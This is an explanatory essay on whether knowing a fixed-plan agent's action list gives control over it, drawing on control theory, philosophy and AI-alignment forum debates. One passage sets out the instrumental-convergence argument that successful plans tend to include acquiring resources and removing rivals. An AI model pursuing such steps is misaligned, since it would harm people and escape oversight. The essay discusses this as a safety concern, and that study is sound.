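# Whether knowing an agent's plan makes it controllable

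## The thought experiment and the ideas it needs

A fixed-plan agent carries out a list of actions settled in advance, whatever happens along the way. The idea comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out what to do before doing it. It has since become a test case in arguments about whether people can keep control of capable machines. The test case raises three questions: whether having the agent's whole list lets someone control it, whether such an agent can obey rules about how it works, and where the pursuit of a goal lies in an agent that only follows a list.

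In the thought experiment, a construction machine stands beside a river. Its memory holds a list of 10,000 actions, each with its starting time. Action 1 is to drive forward 2.4 metres, action 4,312 is to lift a girder four metres and swing it a quarter turn to the left, and action 10,000 is to set down the last panel of the deck. By the end of the list, the machine has built a bridge across the river. It uses no cameras or gauges, so it goes on to action 4,313 wherever action 4,312 left the girder. An engineer on the bank has an exact copy of the list, so on Monday she can tell a visitor what the arm will be doing at three o'clock on Thursday.

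Whether she controls the machine depends first on what she has a copy of, and then on what "knows" and "controls" mean here. She may seem to control it because she knows everything it will do, and most people picture a machine out of control as one that does something nobody foresaw.

### Sequences, policies and planners

An action sequence is an ordered list of actions that does not depend on what anybody observes. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history of observations. For example, a note asking a neighbour to "water the fern on Monday, Thursday and Sunday" gives her an action sequence, while "water the fern whenever the soil is dry" gives her a policy. With the policy, she cannot tell in advance how often she will have to water it.

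An action sequence is a string *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, while a policy is a function π that takes the observations made so far, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, and returns the action *a*ₜ. Every action sequence is also a degenerate policy that returns the same *a*ₜ whatever the observations were. A policy written out in full is a conditional plan, a tree that branches at each observation. If two observations are possible after every action, a tree for ten steps has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries, while the action sequence has only ten.

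Whether a list of actions is a fixed plan depends on what counts as a single action. "Tighten the bolt until it is snug" is really a small policy, because a machine can only carry it out by measuring the resistance and stopping at a certain value. "Turn the wrench through 270 degrees" is an action in the strict sense. The bridge machine counts as a fixed-plan agent only if all 10,000 of its lines are actions in this sense. If one line were "switch on the site computer and do what it recommends", the list would still look fixed, but the machine's behaviour would depend on almost anything.

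A planner is the process that searches for a plan and selects it. It may be separate from whatever carries the plan out. For example, a parent might write a shopping list after considering the week's meals and what is already in the cupboard, then send a child to buy what is on the list. The bridge machine, like the child, carries out a plan made by something else. Its planner might be a program on another computer, or a firm of engineers that finished the job last year and has since gone out of business.

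The remaining two terms, open loop and closed loop, describe whether an agent uses the results of its actions to choose what it does next. A toaster with a timer works in open loop because it heats for two minutes whether the bread is frozen or already brown. An oven with a thermostat works in closed loop because whether its heating element comes on again depends on the temperature the oven has reached.

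The same distinction applies to planning. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, call a planner open-loop if it scores fixed sequences of actions, and closed-loop if it scores later actions as responses to the states the agent may reach. Their example is a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. An open-loop planner scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately. If each side is blocked half the time, each plan fails half the time, and a long safe detour may well score better than both. A closed-loop planner can also score "enter, then take whichever passage is open", which never fails. So the difference affects even the first action, whether to enter the short route.

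Replanning, which means making a new plan during the task based on what has happened, is different from putting branches in a plan. A machine that stops after every action, takes a reading and computes a new list responds to results. But as Nuijten and de Vries point out, an open-loop planner that is run again after each observation still compares only fixed sequences of future actions each time it chooses. The bridge machine's list has no branches, and the machine never makes a second list.

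Their paper belongs to the literature on active inference, a theory of perception and action. In that literature, "policy" often means a distribution over action sequences, which is close to the opposite of the usual meaning given above.

### What "the plan" can mean

An engineer who tells a colleague "I have the plan" could mean any of three things. She might have a list of all 10,000 steps. She might have a policy, which includes instructions for events such as a late delivery or a cracked weld. Or she might mean the goal that the steps were chosen to achieve, as in "the plan is to get traffic over the river by June".

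Suppose a flood carries off the northern pier on the second night. If she knew the steps, she would predict that the machine will keep lowering girders onto a pier that is no longer there. If she knew the policy, she could look up the branch for a missing pier. If she knew the goal, she could infer that an agent still pursuing it would do something about the pier, but not what. On an uneventful day she would notice no difference between the three, which is probably why people call all of them a "plan".

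Writers on AI use the word "plan" just as loosely. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay by Rob Bensinger for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "plans" to mean action sequences that push the world toward a state that is hard enough to reach, and it counts thoughts and written outputs as actions. On that definition, whether a list of steps is a plan depends on where it leads.

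A commenter on *Framing approaches to alignment and the hard problem of AI* extends the word "plan" differently, applying it to a deep Q-network, a program that learns a score for each action in each situation and takes the action with the best score. The commenter sees an "implicit plan" in those scores because a certain action looks good in one state and leads to a second state where another action looks good, and so on. By contrast, a system that searches a tree of possible futures explicitly represents what it will do at the next step and the one after. An observer could copy those steps out and have something like the engineer's list, but the Q-network would give her a table of scores, from which she could read the next action only once she knew what situation the program was in.

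### What there is to know, and what control might be

From her copy of the plan, the engineer knows the machine's actions, but she may not know their consequences. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, expresses this difference in a logic for reasoning about action. He writes δ for a sequence of actions and [δ]φ for the statement that φ is true after the sequence. Whether [δ]φ follows depends on a theory, Σ, which describes the initial situation and what each action changes. If two parties have the same δ but different theories, one may be able to derive [δ]φ when the other cannot. Let δ be the 10,000 actions and φ the statement that a bridge stands. If the planner's theory has rock under the eastern bank and the engineer's has clay, they agree about every movement of the arm but disagree about whether there will be a bridge.

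Incomplete information has a similar effect. Suppose the engineer knows only that at least one of the two banks is firm. Three starting states remain possible (both firm, only the western, only the eastern), and the same list may produce a bridge in the first and a collapse in the others. Belle describes a "credulous" and a "skeptical" standard for checking plans in this situation. A plan meets the credulous standard if it works in at least one state the agent thinks possible, and the skeptical standard only if it works in all of them. "She knows that the list produces a bridge" is a much weaker claim under the credulous standard. The thought experiment also specifies only that the list ends in a bridge, and leaves open what the work does to the fish, the footpath and the houses downstream.

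One may also know the process that chose the actions, and a chess example shows how this differs from knowing the actions or their consequences. In the comments under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, several people argue about whether a perfect book could enable a beginner to beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. One of them remarks that if the book's author could predict Carlsen perfectly, half a page listing the moves would be enough. A beginner with that half page knows every move she will make, and if she trusts the author, she knows that they end in a win. But she can't explain any of the moves or say which list the author would have written if Carlsen had slept badly. The engineer is in the same position if her copy came without the planner's reasons. The same 10,000 lines might have come from a search for the cheapest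 bridge, a search for the quickest one, or a random draw from all the lists that end in a bridge.

"Control" is at least as broad a term. Its most demanding sense is steering, the ability to bring the agent into whichever of a range of states or behaviours one chooses. Control theory has a formal test for whether a system allows this. An engineer who could steer the machine could decide on Wednesday to have it build the bridge fifty metres upstream, or build a jetty instead. Stopping the machine is a weaker form of control. She only needs to be able to halt the work at action 6,000, for example by cutting the electricity, and this may leave her with half a bridge over a busy channel.

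People also call an agent controlled when it meets a specification, a statement of how it must behave while it pursues its task. Examples are "Never swing a load over the footpath" and "stop when a person asks". This sense of control concerns the agent's conduct, so an agent can be controlled even if nobody intervenes.

A washing machine shows that whether people can stop a system, whether they can redirect it, and whether it meets a specification are separate questions. Anyone can stop the machine by pulling the plug, but on many models nobody can switch it from cotton to wool once the drum is turning. The machine also meets the specification that the door stays locked during the spin, whether or not anyone is in the house.

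The sentence "she knows everything it will do, so she controls it" can therefore mean nine different things, from "she has the list of actions, so she can steer the machine" to "she understands how the planner chose, so the machine will keep to its specification". There is no reason to expect all nine to be true or all to be false.

### Where the question comes from

Agents of this kind are a standard exercise in introductory AI courses. The recitation slides for MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004) give a short program for a "problem-solving agent". Each time it runs, the program takes in a percept, meaning whatever its sensors report, and updates its description of the world. If it has no stored actions, it formulates a goal, turns the goal into a search problem and searches for a sequence of actions that solves it. It then returns the first action and stores the rest. While stored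 actions remain, each later run still updates the description but simply returns the next action, so new percepts don't affect what the agent does until the sequence runs out.

*Problem-solving agents*, a lecture slide from the National University of Singapore, describes the same arrangement, in which the agent takes actions from a queue "without recomputation". The slide leaves students to consider what this means for unexpected results and noisy environments. Its agent is a little less rigid than the bridge machine, since it plans again from the current state when the queue is empty.

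The question about control is newer, and much of the argument has taken place on internet forums. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo debated how hard it is to align AI, or get AI systems to pursue what people want. One hope they discussed was a system that only states plans and leaves people to carry them out. Soon after, a forum user called Raemon posted *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In it, somebody asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. An optimistic researcher proposes to read the plans and discard the unfriendly ones. The dialogue gives two objections: he may be unable to tell which plans are unfriendly, and he may have to read an enormous number before he reaches a good one. Wentworth thinks "the hard part lives in the choosing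 of the plans". Nate Soares of MIRI adds in the comments that in a large and chaotic world the full plan is too big to write down in advance.

Bensinger's essay went further and placed the danger in the action sequences themselves, calling it a misconception to look for it in something murky about "agents". Ngo disagreed sharply. In a reply that Bensinger copied into the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he wrote that agents which try to achieve goals are exactly what worries him, and that calling this a misconception was false. The defence of Bensinger in the same comments rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals. Successful plans will therefore tend to include acquiring resources and removing rivals. According to this defence, the tendency comes from the problems that plans have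 to solve, so it would be there whoever or whatever carried out the plan.

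## Why predicting an agent is not the same as controlling it

The engineer beside the river can predict the bridge machine perfectly, but she may not be able to steer it. Control theory, the mathematics of directing systems through their inputs, treats the ability to steer a system as a separate property with its own test. The test is easiest to understand on a system much simpler than a construction machine.

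### Kalman's test

Rudolf Kalman, an engineer and mathematician, developed the test around 1960. It applies to a system whose state at time *t* is a list of numbers, *x*(*t*), and which changes by the rule

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*).

The matrix *A* describes how the system's state changes without input. The input *u*(*t*) is a number chosen from outside at each step, and *B* describes how the input changes the state. The system is controllable if, for any two states, some series of inputs takes it from the first to the second. To test this when the state consists of *n* numbers, one puts the columns *B*, *AB*, *A*²*B* and so on, up to *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*, side by side in a matrix. The system is controllable if the rank of this matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which its columns point, equals *n*.

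Suppose a trolley rolls along a straight track without friction. Its state is its position in metres and its speed in metres per second, and each step lasts one second. *A* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so every second the position grows by the speed, and the speed stays the same. If the trolley starts at position 0 at 2 metres per second and nobody touches it, after *t* seconds it will be at 2*t* metres, still moving at 2 metres per second.

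Suppose there are three such trolleys, each with a different lever. The first lever controls a motor that changes the trolley's speed. The second controls a hoist that sets the trolley down farther along the track without changing its speed. The third isn't connected to anything.

| Lever | *B* | *AB* | Rank of [*B*, *AB*] | What the operator can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | Position and speed |
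| Hoist | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | Position only |
| Disconnected | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | Nothing |

The rank matters because, after two seconds, the state differs from the forecast by *u*(0)*AB* + *u*(1)*B*. With the motor, this difference is (*u*(0), *u*(0) + *u*(1)), and the operator can give it any value. Suppose she wants the trolley at rest at the 10-metre mark after two seconds. The forecast puts it at 4 metres, moving at 2 metres per second, so she needs a difference of +6 in position and −2 in speed. Inputs of 6 and then −8 produce this difference. With the hoist, both inputs change only the position. She can get the trolley to the 10-metre mark, but it will still be moving at 2 metres per second, and she couldn't change that speed even with more time.

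Without any input, the forecast is the same for all three trolleys because it depends only on *A* and the starting state. A person could therefore know the forecast exactly and still not know which lever was attached.

The test doesn't measure how hard the steering is. Inputs of 6 and −8 are violent jolts, and a motor that can change the speed by at most 1 metre per second each second would need at least five seconds to bring the trolley to rest at the same mark. The test is also exact only for systems that follow a rule of this form, and a machine that lifts girders doesn't. But the bridge machine is like the trolley with the disconnected lever in that nothing the engineer does with her copy of the list affects what the machine does next. If she could write to the machine's memory, she would have an input, but this would come from her access and not her knowledge, since a vandal who overwrote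 line 6,000 without reading it would also change the machine's behaviour.

Kalman also defined observability. A system is observable if someone who sees only a reading, *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*), can work out the system's state from a run of readings. The test is whether *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on, stacked as rows, have full rank. If an observer sees only the trolley's position, *C* is (1, 0) and *CA* is (1, 1), so the rank is 2, and she can work out the speed by comparing two positions. If she sees only a speedometer, *C* and *CA* are both (0, 1), so the rank is 1, and she can't work out the trolley's position from any number of readings.

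The test for observability doesn't involve *B*, nor does the test for controllability involve *C*. The trolley with the disconnected lever is fully observable to anyone who can see its position, but completely uncontrollable. The reverse can also happen. If the trolley with the motor has only a speedometer, some series of inputs would bring it to rest at the 10-metre mark, but an operator who doesn't know where it started can't tell which one.

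### What else people have meant by control

Some people define control too broadly, saying that one thing controls another whenever it determines what the other does or changes its state. A falling tree determines what happens to the fence beneath it, but the tree would have fallen the same way if the fence had stood two metres further off. By this definition, the machine's list would also control the engineer, since she arranges site visits around it. A narrower suggestion is that control means selecting something by a criterion. The planner did this when it picked this list because it ends in a bridge, but the engineer played no part in the selection, which was over before she received her copy.

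Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes causation from control by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner decides where to aim but can't affect the shell once it has left the barrel, whereas the pilot of a remote-controlled aircraft can change its course until it lands. In the 1980s Dennett had proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants. He specified the normal range because a driver controls her car even though she can't make it fly. By this definition the gunner controls the gun but not the shell in flight, and a spectator who has calculated where the shell will land controls neither.

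Another definition requires less than control over a whole range of states. *Looking for Control* (Eichman, 2005), a paper on moral responsibility, takes it from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. A person has "restricted control" over an event if she can both bring it about and prevent it. "Unrestricted control" also requires the same power over every event on which that event depends. Nobody has that, because everything a person does depends on her having been born. The engineer lacks even restricted control if all she has is the list. She knows that the arm will lift a girder at action 4,312, but the list gives her no way to prevent the lift, or to bring it about if it had not been listed.

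Engineers usually describe control as a continuing process. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by measuring it, comparing it with a reference value, and switching the heating on or off to reduce the difference. So a controller needs something to measure, a way to measure it, a reference value, a set of actions that affect what it measures, and a rule for choosing among those actions. A thermostat has all five, although it cannot predict the temperature an hour from now. An engineer with a list of a robot arm's future positions could compare them with where she wants the arm to be, but she would still lack actions that move the arm and a rule for choosing among them.

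Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands* describes the same idea in terms of messages. One system controls another if it receives statements from it and sends commands to it. A car's driver receives sights and sounds from the car and the road, and turns the wheel in response. Principia Cybernetica Web adds that the controller may change the controlled system in any way, even by destroying it, while the controlled system affects the controller only by changing what the controller perceives. The engineer's list is a remarkably complete set of statements, but she sends no commands.

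Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, quotes a 1964 account by Donald MacKay, in which the input to a control system determines the form of the output without supplying all its energy. A driver's hands, for example, determine where a car goes but supply almost none of the energy that moves it. Winning adds that the effect must depend systematically on what the controller has detected. A moth that short-circuits an electric fan therefore doesn't control the fan, even though it has a large effect for very little energy. Winning calls the fan's ordinary working "ballistic", because its structure carries it through a predictable sequence, and says that control of such a machine usually lies with a human operator outside it. The sequence is equally predictable whether or not an operator is there to control the fan.

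### Eclipses, cars, chess programs and weather

Since predicting something and steering it are separate, people should sometimes be able to do either one without the other. For example, they can predict a solar eclipse but not control it. Astronomers already know that the Moon's shadow will cross south-west England in September 2090. Nobody can delay it, but people can use the forecast to decide where to watch it.

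A car on a dry road is both predictable and controllable, at least to its driver. Her knowledge of it is mostly conditional. She can control the car because she knows that it will go left if she turns the wheel left, and that it will stop before the crossing if she brakes at this speed. A passenger who wants to know where the car will be at noon needs a forecast that includes what the driver will decide. The better the car responds to its driver, the less the passenger can predict without knowing her intentions. The engineer's list is like a forecast of where the car will be at every minute of the day, without any information about what turning the wheel does.

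Chess programs are the standard example of something that people can control but not predict. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well as it did by making those moves. So to build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up predicting its exact moves, though they could still predict that it would probably win. Vingean uncertainty, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is this combination of being less sure what an agent will do and more sure of the outcome.

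Someone can be surer of how a game will end than of the moves that lead there. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its human opponent writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. If there are 20 and she has no idea, she can give each 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. She has the same expectations about the next move for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move she thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, its search has probably found something better than the moves she had in mind, and her chances have got worse. With unlimited computing power, she could follow every line of play to its end, and her beliefs about the moves would determine her beliefs about the result. The uncertainty also disappears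 in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best move.

An operator can still control the program. She can switch it off in the middle of a game. She can also reverse the sign of the scores it gives to positions, and it will then look for ways to lose, with moves that may be just as hard to foresee. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, makes a related point about a novice who plays a strong program. The novice can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but he knows that it won't knock the board over. He knows this because the program can do so little outside the game, and he could be less sure about an equally unpredictable program that had an arm or an internet connection.

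We can neither predict nor control the weather a month from now, and these two failures are connected. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, shows how quickly prediction can fail in a much smaller system. When a pinball bounces between round discs, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold at each collision. AI Impacts calculates that if the uncertainty starts at the size of an atom, it is as large as the discs after 12 bounces. 5¹² is about 240 million, and that many atoms in a row would stretch a couple of centimetres.

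The weather is sensitive in a similar way, so people influence it all the time. Eichman describes a man whose walk from his car to the campus stirs the air and contributes to a hurricane in Florida. In a sense he has an input to the hurricane, but he doesn't control it, because he doesn't know which walks would cause a storm and which would prevent one. If he could predict how the atmosphere would respond to each possible walk, he might be able to steer storms by choosing among them. Prediction therefore matters for control, because someone who already has an input also needs to know what it does.

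### Beating an agent whose moves one knows

Generals, bidders and card players work hard to hide their plans, which suggests that knowing an agent's plan gives some control over it. The best argument that the engineer controls the machine starts from this fact, and rock-paper-scissors is a convenient way to examine that argument.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player has a copy of the list of 100 throws that her opponent will follow. For each throw, one reply wins, one loses and one draws, so she can produce any pattern of results she likes. She can win all 100 rounds, whereas without the list she could expect to win about 33 against throws picked at random. She can also lose every round, or win only the even-numbered ones. Her control over the results satisfies even the demanding definitions of control. But the opponent makes the same 100 throws whichever pattern she chooses, so knowing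 the list gives her no control over the opponent.

A player who knows her opponent's throws in advance can control the outcome because it also depends on her own throw. If the opponent instead read out sums of money from a list and she had to pay them, a copy of the list would give her time to get the money but no control over how much she paid.

The engineer could also move the machine and its girders fifty metres upstream before it starts. The same 10,000 actions might then build a bridge there, provided the banks are alike. For some purposes that is all the control anyone wants, since people care where the bridge is and not how the arm moves. This is a good reason to want the list. But she needs a crane to lift the machine, and having the list doesn't give her one. She can use the list to work out which of her options would be useful, but she may have very few. Sometimes the movements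 themselves are the problem. If a girder is going to swing over the footpath on Thursday, she can close the footpath, but she can't make the machine swing the girder the other way.

Knowing the opponent's policy can give the player control if that policy responds to what she does. Suppose the opponent opens with rock and then always throws whatever would have beaten her previous throw. Her throws are then an input channel, meaning an outside signal on which the opponent's later actions depend. If she wants it to throw paper, she throws rock the round before. She can use this method to make it play any sequence of throws she likes from the second round on.

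But she can't always get everything she wants, because each of her throws decides both the result of the current round and the opponent's next throw. If she plays to win, she answers the opening rock with paper, and the opponent throws scissors next. She answers scissors with rock, which leads to paper, and answers paper with scissors, which leads to rock again. As long as she keeps winning, the opponent repeats the cycle of rock, scissors, paper. To make it throw rock every time, she has to throw scissors every time and lose every round.

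An agent whose policy is known can still be steered only to the states that its inputs can reach. If the opponent's rule never produces paper, nothing she does will make the opponent play paper, just as nothing the hoist does will change the trolley's speed. Even when some input would work, it may be too hard to find. A computer lock, for example, may scramble whatever a person types and open only if the result matches a stored value. A thief who has copied the program and the stored value knows the lock's policy completely, and knows that some password will open it. But if the scrambling is good, he can't work backwards from the stored value and has to guess. A password of sixteen random letters has about 4 × 10²² possibilities, which would take more than a million years to try at a billion guesses a second.

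This helps to explain why people hide their plans. Dennett discusses the writer Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agrees, but adds that a person who loves his strings will guard them against anyone who wants to pull them. To do that, he has to keep his thinking private, but he doesn't have to be absolutely unpredictable. A person has many strings because she responds to what she sees and hears, and someone who knows how she responds can choose what to show her. The bridge machine has no cameras or gauges, so someone who reads its list may be able to get the better of it, but can't steer it by choosing what it senses.

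### Forecasts that an agent can falsify

An agent that responds to its surroundings may also respond to a forecast about itself. In the 1960s MacKay and the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that this limits what a forecaster can do, even if the agent's present state fully determines its behaviour.

MacKay argued that a forecast can become false when the agent hears and believes it. Suppose a scientist could read the complete state of a woman's brain and calculate that she is about to order tea. If he keeps quiet, he may well be right. If he tells her and she believes him, her brain is no longer in the state he used for the calculation, and she may order coffee. He could try to allow for the effect of telling her, but if she is determined to order whichever drink he doesn't announce, anything he announces will be wrong. He can still write down the right answer and show it to her afterwards.

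Scriven's argument doesn't require anybody to tell her the forecast. If she wants to defy it and has the same data and methods as the scientist, she can work it out herself, however carefully he hides it, and then do something else. But both of them need time to calculate. Each calculation has to include the other, and nothing guarantees that both will finish. If he has a much faster computer, she may have to order before she knows what she is supposed to defy. So the argument counts against the possibility of a forecaster who could predict every possible agent, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is unpredictable.

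Most agents aren't so contrary, and a forecaster can sometimes find an announcement that stays true after people hear it. Suppose a radio station announces that *p* per cent of drivers will take the bridge tomorrow, and 80 − 0.6*p* per cent then take it, because some want to avoid the queue. If the station announces 80, only 32 per cent take the bridge, but if it announces 50, then 50 per cent do. Sometimes more than one announcement would come true. If a trusted expert says a bank is about to fail, its customers may rush to withdraw their money and bring it down, but if she says the bank is sound, they may leave their money where it is. An expert who can make either forecast come true is choosing what happens to the bank. She can do this because the customers listen to her, so her forecasts work as an input like any other.

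An agent may be able to falsify a forecast it has never heard by noticing what somebody has done because of it. During the Second World War, when decoded messages told the British where an enemy convoy would be, they often made sure the enemy saw a reconnaissance plane overhead before attacking. The enemy could then blame the plane and keep using the same codes. When the British had no such cover story, they sometimes had to leave the information unused, because they might have lost the source by acting on it.

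The engineer would face the same problem with a machine that had cameras and replanned every night. Suppose she reads its plan on Monday, sees that it will swing a girder over the footpath on Thursday, and has the girders taken away on Tuesday. That night the machine finds the stockpile empty and makes a new plan, perhaps to start on the other bank, where some girders remain. Her copy of the plan is now wrong about Thursday because she acted on it. If she also knows how the machine makes its plans, she may be able to work out the new one before it starts, and even to choose which girders to remove so that it makes a plan she likes.

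With the original machine, her copy would stay correct all week. On Thursday the arm would come down over the empty stockpile, close its grab on nothing, swing a quarter turn left, and go on to action 4,313.

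## Whether a fixed sequence of actions can reach a difficult goal

A machine that fails to pick up a part and carries on as if it had will not finish a bridge. The thought experiment avoids this problem by assuming that the list of 10,000 actions works. In practice, someone has to find such a list, and for many hard tasks none may exist.

### Errors over 10,000 steps

Suppose each of the machine's actions does what the planner intended 99.9% of the time, failures are independent, and any single failure ruins the bridge. The chance that *n* actions all succeed is then 0.999ⁿ. This is 0.90 for 100 actions, 0.37 for 1,000, and about 0.00005 for 10,000, or one bridge in 22,000 attempts. To finish a 10,000-action bridge half the time, the machine would need actions that succeed 99.993% of the time. To finish it 99 times in 100, it would need actions that fail only about once in a million.

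The chance of success is often higher in real work, because many failures don't matter. If only one action in ten is critical, the machine has 1,000 critical actions and its chance is back to 0.37. But errors too small to ruin anything by themselves can add up. If each of 10,000 movements along a track leaves the machine a millimetre too far forward or back at random, it will typically end up about ten centimetres from where it should be. If a worn wheel makes every movement a millimetre too long, the machine will end up ten metres off.

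A machine would do far better if it could check each action and retry once when the action failed. An action would then fail only if both attempts failed, which happens once in a million actions, so the machine would finish the bridge 99% of the time. On average, it would repeat only ten actions in the whole job. This assumes that the check is reliable and that a failed attempt leaves things much as they were. The machine could probably retry a bolt that didn't catch, but it might not be able to retry placing a girder that fell into the river.

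A machine without sensors could instead guard against failures by performing every action twice. For some actions this works just as well, since pressing a lift button twice still calls one lift. But a machine that drives forward 2.4 metres twice ends up 2.4 metres too far along the bank. So a planner can protect a fixed list this way only if doing each action twice has the same effect as doing it once.

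### What branches are worth, and what they cost

A planner that foresees a failure can write a branch for it. Suppose a route has ten obstacles in a row like the one in the blocked-passage example, each equally likely to be on the left or the right. A fixed list of actions gets through once in 1,024 attempts on average, while a conditional plan gets through every time.

Nuijten and de Vries also compared the two kinds of plan in a simulated maze, where five positions form a ring and one of two positions is the goal. The agent can visit a cue to learn which one is the goal, but it then restarts from a random position on the ring. It scores 1 for finishing at the goal, −1 for finishing elsewhere on the ring, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit. These scores assume the maze's highest setting for how reliable moves are. A fixed sequence can include a visit to the cue, but the moves listed after it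 will end at the goal only one time in five, for an average score of −0.6, so the safe exit is a better choice.

In the experiment, planners that valued information and could make later actions depend on the agent's position went to the cue and then reliably reached the goal. When Nuijten and de Vries kept the value on information but removed that dependence, the planner could no longer reach the goal reliably. It could still plan to find out where the goal was, but it could not plan different actions for each possible location.

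The problem with branches is that a long task requires so many. A plan with one yes-or-no observation after each of 50 steps has 2⁵⁰ − 1 entries, or about 10¹⁵. An engineer reading one entry a second would need 36 million years to read them all. The bridge machine takes 10,000 steps, and a plan with only about 270 would already have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

One compromise is to allow only a few branches. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) studies plans with at most *k* branches, where *k* = 0 gives a fixed sequence. With *k* = 0, the planner still updates its beliefs after each action, but since there are no observations to change them, it can do this beforehand and the result is still a list. If each branch has two sides, a 50-step plan with three branches has at most four endings and 200 entries, which an engineer could read in an afternoon.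 However, the plan's success would still depend on whether the planner had chosen the right three contingencies to prepare for.

### Soares's objection to plans written in advance

In a comment on Raemon's dialogue, Soares imagines a reasoner doing biology experiments, and someone who tries to "unroll" it into a plan that doesn't contain the reasoner. The plan needs a branch for every way each experiment might come out. With 20 experiments and ten possible results for each, there are 10²⁰ possible series of results.

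Planning for every possible result takes a lot of thinking as well as memory. After a surprising result, a scientist may have to rethink what kind of thing she is studying. A planner that writes every branch in advance has to do this for every result that might occur, whereas a reasoner that waits has to do it only for the 20 that do occur. Soares therefore regards reasoners as a way of compressing plans. The instruction "do some science and digest the actual results" replaces a tree of branches that nobody could write.

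He concludes that people who ask an oracle for a plan to do something very hard will get one of four responses. The oracle may report that it found no plan, or it may run out of memory and time. It may return a plan that includes running a reasoner, and they must then make sure the reasoner is safe. Or it may take in observations as they arrive and return one action at a time, in which case its users have to worry about the oracle itself.

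How much this rules out depends on how chaotic the task is. Soares grants that a plan with no reasoner in it might find a cure for cancer through an enormous amount of fast trial and error. But he knows of no "pivotal act" (a single achievement big enough to remove the danger from AI) that looks that easy. He also thinks an oracle couldn't list all its moves at the start of a chess game, because even chess can unfold in too many ways.

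Others in the thread replied that a narrower chess task might have a short answer. Against one particular opponent, an oracle could look for forcing lines, in which each move leaves only one sensible reply. One commenter calculated that if each reply in a 40-move line is 98% predictable, the line has about a 45% chance of being played to the end, which would be remarkable for a beginner facing a world champion. But a champion who suspected a prepared line could escape it with one slightly inferior move, so the list of moves would work best against someone who didn't know it existed.

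Soares offers no measurements to support his argument, and the number of branches can make a task look harder than it is. Many branches of a tree may call for the same action. A walker who has passed nine obstacles, each on the left or the right, could have taken any of 512 routes, but her next move depends only on which side of the tenth is open. If a planner can identify in advance which features of a situation matter, it can replace the tree with a few rules and leave out the reasoner. Soares's argument is most convincing for research, where scientists often learn what matters only by doing the work.

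### Short rules in place of long trees

Robot programmers have developed several kinds of short rule. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, describes one that consists of an ordered list of conditions, each paired with an action. The agent looks down the list for the first condition that holds, and carries out the action beside it for as long as that condition remains the first true one. His program for driving a robot to a given place has three rules:

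1. If the robot is at the place, do nothing.
2. If it is facing the place, move forward.
3. Otherwise, turn.

If somebody shoves the robot off course, the second condition becomes false, and the robot turns until it faces its destination again. If somebody carries it to its destination, the first condition becomes true, and it stops. The program has no branch for either event. A robot with the fixed list "turn 40 degrees, move forward six metres" would drive six metres past the destination after being carried there.

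The programmer writes the rules backward from the goal, so that each action normally brings about the condition of a rule higher up. For example, turning makes the robot face the place, and moving forward gets it there. If some rule also applies in every situation, occasional failures only delay the robot. Soares has elsewhere linked wanting to this habit of returning to a target after every setback. Nilsson assumes that the robot's surroundings change slowly compared with its computations, and that its actions usually have their normal effects, which might not be true on ice, where the robot might turn forever.

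A plan can also contain a loop. *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) uses the example of a tree of unknown thickness that loses one unit with each chop. No fixed number of chops is right for every tree, but a loop of chopping, looking, and repeating if the tree is still standing works for all of them. The same loop works if one chop in ten does nothing. A tree ten units thick then takes about 11 chops on average, while a list of exactly ten chops would fell it only 35% of the time.

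A weakness of loops is that they may never end. Belle imagines that some trees are made of metal, so chopping has no effect on them. A robot following the loop would keep chopping a metal tree indefinitely, whereas a robot with a list of ten chops would stop after ten.

### How much a controller has to see

These rules can be short because the agent's observations supply whatever the programmer left out. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, provides a way to measure how much they have to supply. If a system is in state *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

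*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, and a switch that is certainly off has an entropy of 0. If a controller's reading *C* tells it something about the starting state *X*, the mutual information *I*(*X*; *C*) is the average amount by which the reading lowers the entropy of *X*. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved that

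Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves by using its reading. The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any available action could achieve without a reading, from any distribution of starting states. So each bit the controller learns about the system can add at most one bit of reduction.

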